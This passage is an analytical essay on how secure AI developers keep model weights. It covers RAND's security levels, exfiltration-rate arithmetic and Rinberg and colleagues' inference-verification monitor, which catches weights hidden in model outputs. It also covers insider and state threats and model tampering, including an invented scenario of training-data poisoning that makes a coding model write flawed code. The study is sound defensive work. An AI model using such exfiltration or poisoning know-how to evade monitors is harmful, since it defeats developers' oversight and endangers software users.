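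This argument also applies to "likely." Protection that is "likely" to work could leave a 20 percent yearly chance of losing a dangerous model or a 0.1 percent chance, and these are very different risks to accept on the public's behalf. RAND partly answers this by saying that the levels do not by themselves imply what security outcomes are required. But an official who adopts SL3 as a requirement still accepts some chance of theft and cannot tell from the definition how large it is.

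The comparison with safety equipment is limited, however. Engineers can test thousands of valves and expect the next thousand to behave similarly, but an attacker chooses the weakest point and the most damaging moment, and changes methods when a defense improves.

The inputs for an AI company are correspondingly poor. Suppose analysts agree only that 1 to 20 capable operations will target the company each year, and that each has a 0.1 to 10 percent chance of success. The yearly chance of theft is then between 0.1 and 88 percent. A simulation would turn these ranges into a smooth curve with a precise average, but the average would depend mostly on how the analysts spread their guesses within the ranges.

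### The cost of an attack

A price may seem easier to find than a probability, because security researchers buy and sell software flaws. RAND gives the example of an estimate that "it costs $500,000 to buy or develop" a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. If every route to the weights cost an attacker at least $50 million, a company could use that figure as the measure of its protection. A commercial thief would compare it with the cost of training a similar model, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and might decide that theft wasn't worth the risk.

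RAND rejects attacker cost as a measure of protection against states and other attackers with large existing capabilities, because the marginal cost of an attack can be far lower than the total cost of the capabilities behind it. Suppose an intelligence agency spends $50 million on tools and uses them against 100 targets. The average is $500,000 per target, but attacking one more company may add only the cost of staff time. A defender who assumes that the agency must pay the full $50 million each time will badly underestimate the danger.

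The reply is strong against a simple price tag but weaker against a careful estimate of marginal cost, because using a secret tool can reduce its future value. RAND itself notes that each use of a widely applicable flaw risks exposing it, and a flaw that the vendor discovers and repairs is lost for every later operation. A state might reasonably save its best tools for targets that matter more. This potential loss is part of the marginal cost, but only the attacker knows how much it values the tool.

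RAND's attacker classes already separate the two kinds of cost. OC4, for instance, has a budget of up to $10 million for the specific operation, plus "vast infrastructure" that the state has already paid for. Listing the two separately gives a defender more information than a single total would. It also shows how much of a state's strength lies outside the budget figure, the only part that the factors of 10 and 100 describe.

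Prices also change quickly. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. An estimate of attack cost therefore needs a date and a list of the routes it covers. The cheapest route matters most, since fifty-million-dollar protection against hacking is worth little if an employee would copy the file for $100,000.

### The time needed to copy the weights

Model weights are much larger than most secrets. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. Because a connection's speed is physically limited, a defender who controls every connection can calculate a minimum copying time without guessing how skilled the attacker is.

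RAND uses this idea in its benchmarks, with different limits at different levels. The table shows what several rates would mean for a one-terabyte model. The last column assumes that the thief accepts a copy compressed to a quarter of the size, since models with only four bits per weight still perform decently.

| Outgoing rate | Full copy | Quarter-size copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
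| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (limit for an isolated network at SL5) | 20 months | 5 months |
| 5 percent of the weights a year (suggested limit at SL4) | 20 years | 5 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (one example at SL3) | 285 years | 71 years |

The SL5 limit looks weaker than the others because it covers a different route. It applies to documents and storage devices taken out of an isolated network, and several people must approve every removal. SL5 also keeps the SL4 limit on continuous connections.

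Some of RAND's figures are inconsistent. For SL3 it suggests limiting total output to 1 percent of the weights a year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. If every researcher used the full quota, the total would be 600 gigabytes a year, sixty times the limit. RAND also equates 400 kilobytes an hour with about 100 bits per second, but the correct figure is about 100 bytes, or nearly 900 bits, per second. These errors do little harm, because RAND offers the numbers as examples and says that the 5 percent threshold at SL4 needs more research. An advantage of using numbers is that readers can find such errors with simple arithmetic, which they can't do with a word like "likely".

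Defenders can use copying time as a measure of security by comparing it with the time they need to notice and stop a theft. A team that reliably detects unusual traffic within two days would interrupt a nine-day copy but not a two-hour one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before people can react, leaks that take days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the model may be obsolete before the thief has all of it. Defenders aim to slow a theft enough to move it from the first group to the last.

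Low limits on outgoing data are hard to apply to a model that serves the public. According to Rinberg and colleagues, providers must often let hundreds of gigabytes a day move in and out of their data centers. A service that sends its customers a terabyte a day would use up a yearly allowance of 50 gigabytes in 72 minutes. An intruder who controlled the servers might hide parts of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, and a limit high enough to serve customers would also be high enough to let the intruder steal the weights this way.

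Rinberg and colleagues propose to check the answers themselves. A language model produces text one token at a time and makes a random choice among likely tokens. A number called a seed determines these choices, so the same model with the same request and seed should give nearly the same answer. Their system uses this in four steps:

1. The server that handles customer requests logs each request, the answer and the seed.
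2. A separate, protected server picks a random sample from the log and runs a trusted copy of the model on it.
3. For each token in the answer, that server estimates how likely an honest run with the same seed would have been to produce it.
4. The security team investigates answers that differ too much from what the trusted copy would have produced.

The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. In the experiments, these differences left the next token uncertain at only about 2 percent of positions. Checking also takes less computing time than producing the answer, since the trusted copy can process a finished text in a single pass.

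The small remaining uncertainty limits how much information anyone can hide in an answer. A position where the checker would accept only one token can hide nothing, and one where it would accept two can hide at most one bit. In general, the maximum number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable tokens. Adding up the maximums for every position gives a limit for the whole answer, whatever the hiding method.

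To measure that limit, Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from a public collection of conversations and generated answers of up to 500 tokens with four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, their checks cut the information that could leak to less than 0.5 percent, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. A thief hiding a one-terabyte model in a terabyte of daily traffic would then need more than 200 days to copy it, instead of about one. The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1 percent, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 percent, and the rate affects how many alarms someone would have to investigate.

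The 200-day figure is better supported than any estimate of a state's chance of success, because it follows from a proof and a measurement. Its stated assumptions are that the logs are trustworthy, the checking server is free of intruders, and the attacker has no other way to get the weights out, such as a side channel or a stolen disk. Rinberg and colleagues also treat the weights as data that a thief can't compress. If a quarter-size copy were good enough, 200 days would shrink to 50. Their method detects a theft but doesn't stop it, so the extra time helps only if someone acts on the warning.

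Rinberg and colleagues present their work as a step from SL3 toward SL4 and a basis for SL5. Copying time is compatible with security levels here because levels are defined by the attacker, while copying time describes one part of the defense. Neither replaces the other, since a long copying time over the network doesn't protect against someone who carries a drive out of the building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) combines physical restrictions with one-way network links and mathematical proofs about critical components.

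### Whether anyone could support the numbers

The evidence for a yearly probability is best for the least capable attackers. Amateurs and opportunistic criminals attack so many companies that investigators and insurers can count the results, and most companies are similar enough for the counts to be informative. State operations are fewer, and defenders discover only some of them. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. A probability based on detected attacks would therefore be too low.

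This is a good objection to the statistics, but it also applies to the levels, because whoever judges that a system would "likely" stop an OC4 operation lacks the same data. Experts with access to secret cases may know more than the public record shows, and RAND consulted six government specialists, but readers can't check what those specialists knew.

Test attacks can supply limited evidence. If a company survives four independent test attacks, the result is still consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with a success rate of up to 53 percent per attack. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without a single success, which would take 750 years at four a year. Testers can repeat small checks much more often, such as trying to send data past a rate limit, but these show how well one component works, not how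 the whole company would fare against a determined state.

A claim that a company has a 0.3 percent yearly chance of losing its weights to a state would be worse than an SL4 label, because the decimal would imply evidence that nobody has. A range would be better than either. A company would be uncomfortable publishing "between 1 and 40 percent a year, assuming ten serious attempts," but an official could see from it how little anyone knows and which assumption to question. RAND could add such ranges to its existing definitions and keep the five levels.

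Copying time is the only measure that companies could adopt now with good support. A developer could publish the maximum outgoing rate for each place where it keeps weights, the smallest copy it considers useful to a thief, and how quickly its staff detected the last simulated theft. Within days, an outside tester could check the outgoing rates and the detection time. It would be hard to agree on even a range for the chance that a top intelligence service would succeed by any route, since some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker and others thought nothing could seriously hinder the strongest.

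## The case that no level can be promised against a determined state

Some critics think SL5 is only an aspiration, because a determined state with years to steal a file will succeed whatever the defender does. RAND's wording is consistent with this view, since SL5 requires only a plausible claim of protection.

### A dispute over 80 to 90 percent

Two commenters argued about this in December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. They were responding to *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, a post about preparing for AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. One wrote that a developer with such AI would need SL5, or "state proof" security, and that companies weren't on track for it. The other, jbash, who used to work in formal security, answered that state-proof security doesn't exist.

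The advocate of SL5 then said that an attempt to steal the weights should have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing for two years, even if it were among China's three most prioritized cyberattacks of the year. At first jbash took this to mean an effort China ranked with the survival of its state, and wrote that nothing would give 80 percent protection against that, "short of just not creating the target." After the advocate pointed to RAND's definition of OC5, jbash accepted that it described a weaker attacker but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use from that attacker for two years.

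The advocate's figure specifies an attacker, a period and a probability, and it implies a 5 to 11 percent chance of theft each year. If that rate held for a decade, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 to 67 percent. The advocate never promised lasting safety, and expected developers to need even stronger protection soon afterward. But RAND hasn't estimated that its SL5 measures would stop 80 to 90 percent of such efforts, and the advocate gave no other evidence that they would. The figure describes the protection a developer would need, and jbash disputed whether anyone could provide it.

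jbash's evidence is also thin. It consists of professional experience and a complaint that RAND left out many standard spying techniques, none of which jbash named. RAND's list does include bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and wiretaps, although RAND assumes that states also have methods unknown to outside experts. The stronger part of the objection is that the file is in use. The isolated network in RAND's SL5 benchmark doesn't cover the copies in production use, which are probably easier for a spy to reach.

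jbash also predicted that companies would never adopt the measures, least of all the isolated network and the supply chain rules. In jbash's experience, organizations that asked for high assurance refused the only measure that could provide it, then built a "deeply inadequate substitute" and pretended it was equivalent.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. GovAI lists RAND security levels among the measures affected. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate chapter of recommendations for the whole industry. This later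 change fits jbash's prediction that companies would balk at the cost, but not the prediction about disguised substitutes, because Anthropic announced the change openly.

### What experts and past breaches show

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed widely about the top levels. Their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures already stop every attacker, which would make the extra measures on the SL5 list unnecessary, to believing that nothing can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would make them futile. RAND doesn't report how many experts held each view, so its benchmark may reflect a broad middle opinion or a compromise that few of them believed in.

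Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts about protecting unpublished AI techniques. The experts largely accepted that strong protection requires severe, costly measures, but disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the cost. Some specialists in traditional cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproofing and shielding against radio emissions, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential against states. The intelligence specialists may know more about what states can do, or they may be used to budgets that companies don't have.

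Past breaches support this view. RAND lists organizations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security, including Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies. The agencies are the most relevant examples, because the SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to the US government's rules for its most sensitive secrets. The CIA works under those rules, yet WikiLeaks announced in 2017 that it had obtained a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. The comparison is imperfect, because SL5 adds other defenses and hacking tools take up far less space than the weights of a leading model.

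RAND's analysis also mostly assumes a foreign thief who works in secret. A company would find it much harder to resist its own government's police powers or intelligence services.

Evidence about current weaknesses doesn't help settle the dispute. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found all new US AI data centers exposed to Chinese spying. Supporters of SL5 would accept that finding, since they want to build more secure ones.

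### Whether SL5 has become feasible

RAND stated in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible because it believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It left measures that needed new research off the SL5 list, but still expected that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to carry out the whole list.

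In May 2025, Thiergart still considered it an open question whether a company could run models for users under SL5. RAND answered yes in its August 2026 report on secure data centers for running trained models, which described purpose-built SL5 facilities that "can be implemented today using proven technologies."

This is consistent with the 2024 statement, because the new design gives up much of what made the problem hard. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that these constraints make them unsuitable for general use. They would also protect only models that are already trained, so a thief could still steal a model during training. RAND urges others to begin detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence comes from engineering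 analysis and not from a record of resisting attacks.

Thiergart and colleagues, who want SL5 to cover training and research as well, are less confident. Their draft standard of March 2026 reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to keep their memory private, and that chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. They also don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They still define SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest operations, so two years of work haven't produced a firmer promise. Engineers now have a credible design for guarding a finished model that few people use, but not for guarding a company that trains new models and sells them to the public.

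### Why weights may be easier to protect than other secrets

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage accepts most of the pessimists' premises in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025). Attackers need to succeed only once, and they can spend huge sums. Stuxnet, the operation that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. Brundage also accepts that a company can't realistically adopt security that halves the speed of its research while its rivals carry on as before.

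He still thinks companies can protect weights because, as RAND argued, the files are huge and few people need to read them directly. Restricting direct access also reduces the danger from insiders, as Nevo calculated in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). If 50 employees can copy the weights and the company is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. With five such employees, it is about 90 percent. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, and Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be 98 percent sure of each.

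Brundage gives two examples of successful security. Nobody has attacked New York or San Francisco with a stolen nuclear weapon, even though governments must keep such weapons ready for use. The organizations that vouch for the identity of websites also routinely protect their private encryption keys. Billions of people depend on these keys, and some of the keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

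These examples show that people can guard valuable things while still using them, but weights differ from both. Guards can notice that a warhead is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. A closer comparison is the design of the atomic bomb, which Soviet spies obtained from the wartime American project. A private key can stay inside one small device that performs a simple calculation, while a large model runs across many processors. Brundage himself reports that the chip features for protecting data in use don't yet work at the scale of production models.

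He also aims only to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it, not to keep every state out. This goal gets harder to meet as models become more expensive. A $1 billion attack is a poor way to get a model that cost $100 million to train, but a cheap way to get one that cost $5 billion. A state that can't buy enough chips to train its own model might pay even more.

### What a delay is worth

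Protection that fails in the end can still be useful. If routine state operations can't reach the weights, the only state threat left to a company is the few operations that a state gives top priority. A state must then give up some other important target to attack the company. Thiergart similarly argues that developers can make attacks much more expensive even if they don't reach SL5 in time.

The value of delay depends on what the thief wants. Brundage estimated in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of AI model. A state that took two years to steal a model would therefore get one that rivals had long since overtaken. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that this matters for economic competition between countries, although even an old model might put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be.

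Nevo worries more about misuse. If a model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so after its developer releases a better one, so delaying theft helps only if people use the time to prepare. For example, *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* proposes using advanced AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers discover them. These repairs would make a stolen model less useful for hacking and make the theft itself harder.

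### What each side would do

People who think SL5 is attainable want to start on the slowest work now. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most developers at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. It describes the problem as solvable if companies and governments share the work. Brundage would spend public and charitable money on two things every developer could use: chips that protect weights during use, and published designs for interfaces that let staff run or adjust a model without copying it. He would reserve the strictest protection for the few models that need it.

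jbash would rather plan for the aftermath of a theft. Strong enough security would practically shut a developer down, in jbash's view, and leave the field to companies without it. RAND agrees that planning for a stolen model is important but left it out of its 2024 report.

Since nobody can take back a stolen file, such planning has to focus on what the thief does next. A developer could agree in advance whom to warn and what to tell them about the model's dangerous abilities. Governments could strengthen defenses against those dangers and try to restrict the thief's supply of chips, which limits how many copies the thief can run. All of this depends on someone noticing the theft. jbash doubted that companies would prepare even this much, because they would have to admit that their security was likely to fail.

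The remaining option is for a developer to refuse to train a model whose theft would be intolerable, or to wait until it could protect one. Anthropic's old commitment to pause was a conditional version of this policy, and competition weakened it. If one developer holds back and another trains a similar model, a state can steal the other developer's model instead. Restraint therefore works best when all the leading developers agree to it.

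Supporters of SL5 have good reason to plan for theft as well. A 10 to 20 percent chance of having a dangerous model stolen within two years is high enough to justify preparation, which costs far less than a network of secure data centers. The two sides disagree more sharply about whether to train a dangerous model before anyone has shown that its weights can be protected.

### Evidence that could change minds

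A developer's clean record would prove little about whether it could stop the strongest attackers. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attributed to a group sponsored by Russian intelligence, about 18,000 organizations installed a software update containing a backdoor. The attackers then targeted more than 200 of them further, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had access for roughly 14 months before anyone caught them. During that time, a victim could have honestly reported that it knew of no breach. Failed operations can stay secret too, so the public record also omits some of the defenders' successes.

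Intelligence agencies have better evidence, because they know how often their own top-priority operations fail. They could publish their rough success rate against isolated facilities without naming targets, or share it privately with security staff at AI companies. If well-funded operations often failed even after years of trying, jbash's position would be much harder to defend. If they nearly always succeeded within two years, governments would have a strong reason to spend less on SL5 and more on preparing for theft.

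A prototype of RAND's secure data center would allow a more open test if government teams attacked it in the way Nevo proposes. If the attack failed, that would be modest evidence for the design, since a test team would have far less time and money than an OC5 operation and might not know a hostile state's newest methods. A successful attack would be stronger evidence against the design, especially if the team kept finding new ways to take the weights after the designers had blocked the earlier ones.

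## The case that stolen weights are only one way to lose a model

Even if no state could steal a model's weights from a developer's data center, a rival could still train an imitation on the model's answers, and a spy could still find out how the developer built the model. Critics of RAND's scope argue that a grade for weight theft covers only one route, while attackers take whichever route most easily serves their purpose. Dave Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, similarly argues that perfect protection against theft wouldn't stop someone from altering a model or its training data.

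### Why the cheapest route matters

The argument is older than large language models. In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) described a way to work out the cost of attacking a whole system. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and draws the ways of reaching it below. The analyst then adds up the costs of steps that are all required, but counts only the cheapest option when the attacker has a choice.

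In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Suppose the owner raises that person's pay, so that a bribe would now have to be $80,000. The attacker can instead pay thugs $60,000 to threaten the person, so the raise makes the safe only $40,000 more expensive to open.

The same reasoning led Schneier to dismiss a debate among users of PGP, an email encryption program, about how long their keys should be. An attacker who could secretly record a user's keystrokes did not need to break the encryption. Schneier compared using a longer key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a low fence all the way around would do more good.

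But the method also limits the objection. Each goal needs a separate diagram, because the cheapest way to read someone's email may be useless for forging their signature. Attackers also differ in what they are willing to do. Organized criminals will risk prison, whereas graduate students probing a system out of curiosity probably won't bribe anyone. An open route therefore undermines a strong defense only if it leads to something the same attacker wants and is willing to pursue. For an AI model, that depends on which of several quite different losses the attacker wants to cause.

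### Five kinds of loss

A thief who takes the weights has an exact copy of the model, and the developer can't control how it is used. This suits people who want help the developer refuses to provide, such as a terrorist group seeking a weapon. It may also suit a state that has fallen behind in AI. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner worries most about China stealing a model that can do AI research by itself. China could immediately use the copy to develop better models, however far behind it had been.

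An imitation is a different model with similar abilities, usually trained on the original's answers. A commercial rival has no reason to care whether the two models' weights match, as long as customers get comparable results. Brundage describes this kind of distillation as a shortcut and thinks it would be hard to block without making the product less useful. Distillation would probably be less useful to the terrorist group, because the imitator can learn only from answers the provider allows.

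Know-how is most useful to organizations that build models themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its value a "generative advantage," since a stolen training method can improve one generation of models after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's judgments of its answers. An adversary who had learned the technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Training models takes chips, data and skilled engineers, so the most likely thieves are rival developers and the states behind them, although a thief without these resources could sell the secret. In 2024 Aschenbrenner considered know-how more urgent to protect than weights. He argued that a stolen GPT-4 would have done little for China without the know-how, while American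 companies were already working out the techniques for far more powerful successors.

An attacker may be able to control a model's behavior without stealing its weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They name states, insiders, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents as possible attackers. An invented scenario set in 2028 illustrates why a spy agency might prefer tampering to theft. Chinese operatives break into a developer's systems but don't take the weights. Instead, they study how the company filters its training data, then fill public code repositories with examples that will pass the filter. The company's next coding model inserts subtle flaws into American software, and the company doesn't discover the cause until nine months later. Stealing the model would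 have given the operatives a capable coding tool, but not the access to American banks that these flaws provide.

Finally, an attacker who needs only the model's answers can misuse the running service. A fraudster can open an account and try to get around the safeguards. An intruder might secretly run the model on the developer's machines, which would appeal to a state that is short of chips because the victim supplies the computing power. But the developer can notice the misuse and cut off access, which it can't do with a stolen copy.

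### An example with invented costs

Suppose stealing a model's weights costs $10 million and training a good imitation costs $2 million. The developer then improves its security until theft would cost $1 billion, but does nothing else. These figures and all the others in the table are invented.

| What the attacker wants | Routes that would serve | Lowest cost before | Lowest cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
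| A competing product with similar abilities | Theft ($10 million) or imitation ($2 million) | $2 million | $2 million |
| The exact model, without safeguards | Theft ($10 million) | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Techniques for building the next model | Bribing a researcher ($3 million) | $3 million | $3 million |
| Hidden flaws in the code the model writes for customers | Tampering ($5 million) | $5 million | $5 million |
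| A few answers that the service should refuse | Theft ($10 million) or tricking the service ($10,000) | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The added security doesn't affect the commercial rival, which was never going to steal the file. For someone who needs the exact model without safeguards, the price has risen a hundredfold. Whether the developer spent its money well depends on which of these people it had most reason to fear. If a stolen copy could help someone kill thousands of people, that increase alone may justify the whole expense.

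The spending could also hinder the rival later. Suppose the developer finds a way to raise the cost of imitation from $2 million to $50 million. If theft still cost $10 million, the rival would switch to theft, and most of the new protection would be wasted. With theft at $1 billion, the rival would have to spend the full $50 million on imitation.

The example depends heavily on the second attacker needing the exact model rather than an imitation. If imitations became nearly as good as the originals even at dangerous tasks, that attacker could also pay $2 million, and the billion-dollar defense would be worth little. Experiments are needed to find out how close an imitation can get, and this may vary by ability.

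### Why RAND chose weights

RAND gave two reasons for concentrating on weights. One was how much a thief gains by stealing them. Training a leading model takes computing power, data and good algorithms. The finished weights combine the results of all three, so a thief who takes them can skip assembling these inputs. For GPT-4, RAND cited an estimate of thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is a single AI processor running for a year) and a rumor of more than ten terabytes of training data. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a thief probably saves much more than the published training costs, which leave out talent and infrastructure.

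The other reason was that a company can restrict access to one large weight file more easily than to the architecture or the training data. Developers often scrape that data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they have less control over who else has it.

The large reward for stealing weights is a strong reason to protect them, though it applies mainly to thieves who want a finished model. The feasibility of protecting weights is a good reason to start with them, but it doesn't show where the greatest danger lies. If other assets are harder to protect, attackers who can use those instead will target them. Thiergart calls algorithmic secrets much harder to secure than weights, because a valuable one may be only a couple of lines of code.

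RAND's framework also covers mimicry as well as theft of the weights file, and its 38 attack vectors include both model extraction and distillation. Its SL3 benchmark limits how many answers anyone can obtain with one set of credentials. RAND warns that a weakness to either extraction or distillation can expose a model whose security is otherwise comprehensive. By that reasoning, the developer in the example could not justifiably claim a high level after protecting only the file.

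RAND mostly leaves the other three losses out of scope, although it acknowledges that they matter and calls for further work on critical components other than weights. It omits the poisoning of training data, and it covers prompt injection (input written to make a model misbehave) only when the injection causes the model to run code. It considers tampering only as a possible step in a theft. For example, an intruder might fool a model that screens network traffic for malicious data, then exploit that failure to reach the weights.

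RAND also warns that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. A company that excels at keeping unauthorized code off its servers can still lose its weights to a burglar or a bribed employee. RAND was writing about different routes to the weights, so it would be wrong to quote the warning as an admission about know-how or tampering. But the reasoning is the same as Schneier's and applies to any other asset that would serve the attacker equally well.

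### A weight grade is not a company grade

Other ways of losing a model don't make a stolen copy less dangerous or the measures against theft less effective, so the objection doesn't show that RAND was wrong about weights. Aschenbrenner's claim that weights mattered little in 2024 was about GPT-4, and he expected it to stop being true within a few years.

The objection is much stronger against readers who treat a weight grade as a grade for the whole company. That mistake is easy to make, partly because the label "SL4" doesn't include what is being secured. Even Aschenbrenner, who thought know-how needed protection first, recommended RAND's report on weights as the best public resource when he described what guarding both know-how and weights would take.

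The mistake is understandable, because weight security does protect other things. One part of RAND's benchmarks covers the company's network and its sensitive assets other than weights, and includes software updates, passwords, suppliers and office security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took 38 of their 44 attack vectors for algorithmic secrets from the weight framework, and they expect a company to reach a suitable security level for its weights before adding protection for its techniques. Stolen weights can reveal some of those techniques, so protecting the weights helps protect the techniques too. Protecting the techniques can in turn make tampering harder because, as Thiergart points out, attackers can use stolen secrets to plan better-informed sabotage.

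A company that has actually reached SL4 for weights is therefore probably harder to attack in other ways than one at SL1, but the grade doesn't show how much harder. The company might still let hundreds of employees read its most valuable research notes, or train its next model on data that nobody has checked.

Separate labels would prevent some of the confusion, and RAND introduced two in 2026, WSL for weights and ISL for algorithmic secrets. Banerjee and Aarne write that integrity has no equivalent framework that maps the threats, defines levels and gives concrete guidance. This slightly understates what existed by then, because the SL5 Task Force's March 2026 draft covers sabotage as well as theft. But the draft describes only the top level, so a company with weaker defenses against tampering still has no grade to report.

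Until more grades exist, officials should choose what to ask a company based on the loss they want to prevent. A weight grade is directly relevant to keeping an unrestricted copy from a terrorist group, but an official would also have to ask whether the group could get the same help from the public service. An official trying to preserve a national lead in AI would need to know how well the company protects its techniques and how closely a rival could imitate its model. A defense ministry that plans to use the model needs evidence that nobody has tampered with it, and a company could reach WSL5 without having that evidence.

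## Whether attackers can be ranked on one scale

Even for weights alone, a single number from 1 to 5 makes sense only if attackers can be put in one order from weak to strong. Real attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access, and RAND acknowledges that its five classes simplify these differences into a single scale. It calls the classes "monotonic," meaning that each includes every capacity of the classes below it. RAND defined the classes this way rather than finding the pattern by studying attackers.

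The definition is convenient because, if OC4 operations can do everything OC3 operations can, any system that stops OC4 also stops OC3, and an official can treat SL4 as better than SL3 in every respect. RAND wanted a ranking because companies and governments were trying to match more capable models with stricter security, one step at a time. It also advised readers to find the class that best fits the attack they fear, and to adjust their defenses where the fit is poor.

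### An employee and a criminal group

Three attackers from RAND's classes show where the fit is poor:

| Attacker | Class | Access at the start | Money | Hacking skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone professional hacker | OC2 | None | Up to $10,000 | One broadly capable person |
| Criminal group | OC3 | None | Up to $1 million | Ten experienced professionals |
| Disgruntled researcher | OC3 | Significant | Little | Perhaps none |

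One attacker is clearly stronger than another if it has at least as much of every resource and more of at least one. By this test, the criminal group is stronger than the lone hacker. The test does not rank the group against the researcher, because the researcher has more access while the group has more money and skill. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order.

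RAND puts the researcher and the group in the same category, OC3, so it doesn't have to rank one against the other. But it places both above the lone hacker, even though the researcher isn't more capable than the hacker in every way. A researcher with no hacking skill could copy a file that the whole team shares, but couldn't break into a server that needs someone else's login. The hacker might get into that server but doesn't have the researcher's inside access.

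RAND's scoring hides this difference. RAND scores a mixed class on each attack vector by whichever member is best at it. OC3's score for bribery therefore reflects a syndicate's money, while its scores for attacks that start from inside presumably reflect an employee's access. This composite attacker has all the capacities of OC2, although some members of OC3 don't.

A company that can stop an attacker with the combined abilities of two real ones can stop either of them, so planning for the composite is cautious. But a grade doesn't show which attackers a company can't stop. Suppose three companies can all stop a lone hacker. Company A can also stop criminal groups but not its own staff. Company B can stop its own staff but not criminal groups. Company C can keep out most state hackers, but any of 50 engineers could steal the weights. None of them reaches SL3, so all three are at SL2, and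 a customer who knows only the grade can't tell which companies are vulnerable to their own staff and which to criminal groups.

RAND has a good reply in the case of Company C, which is that strong attackers can buy what they lack. A state that can't hack its way in can bribe one of the 50 engineers, which RAND's experts thought likely to work, so a company that is weak against insiders is also weak against states. The single ranking is therefore most believable for the strongest attackers, who have enough money and time to do this. It is least believable around OC2 and OC3, where a hacker with $10,000 can't buy an employee's access and an employee may not be able to buy a hacker's skill.

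Another reason insiders fit the scale badly is that every company has them. A company may reasonably conclude that no foreign state cares about its model and choose a level accordingly. But if it aims for SL2, its threat model leaves out insiders, however many of its staff can reach the weights.

### Defending against everyone in OC3

RAND admits that OC3 is unusually diverse, so its SL3 benchmark includes every measure a company needs against insiders and every measure it needs against criminal groups.

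This works well if the list covers each attacker's routes and the company carries out all of it. In that case, it doesn't matter that nobody can say whether the researcher or the syndicate is stronger. Much of the work also protects against more than one kind of attacker. RAND notes that measures against insiders reduce the danger from outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. For example, if only 20 people can copy the weights, a criminal group has only 20 people worth impersonating.

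Every company then has to pay for both defenses. Suppose protection against insiders costs $10 million, protection against criminal groups also costs $10 million, and $6 million of each sum buys the same things. Both together would cost $14 million. These figures are invented to match RAND's description of similar costs and partial overlap. A company with good reason to fear only its own staff would spend $4 million more than it needed to, and would get no credit on the scale if it spent only $10 million.

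Some measures against insiders can also weaken defenses against outsiders. SL3's two-person rule for sensitive code makes it harder for one employee to plant a flaw, but it may delay an urgent repair that would keep outsiders out. Software that monitors employees' machines needs broad permissions, which makes it an attractive target for outside hackers. The SolarWinds product that Russian spies used to reach thousands of organizations was itself a network monitoring tool. A good security team can manage these conflicts, but not by simply combining a list of measures against insiders with a list of measures against outsiders.

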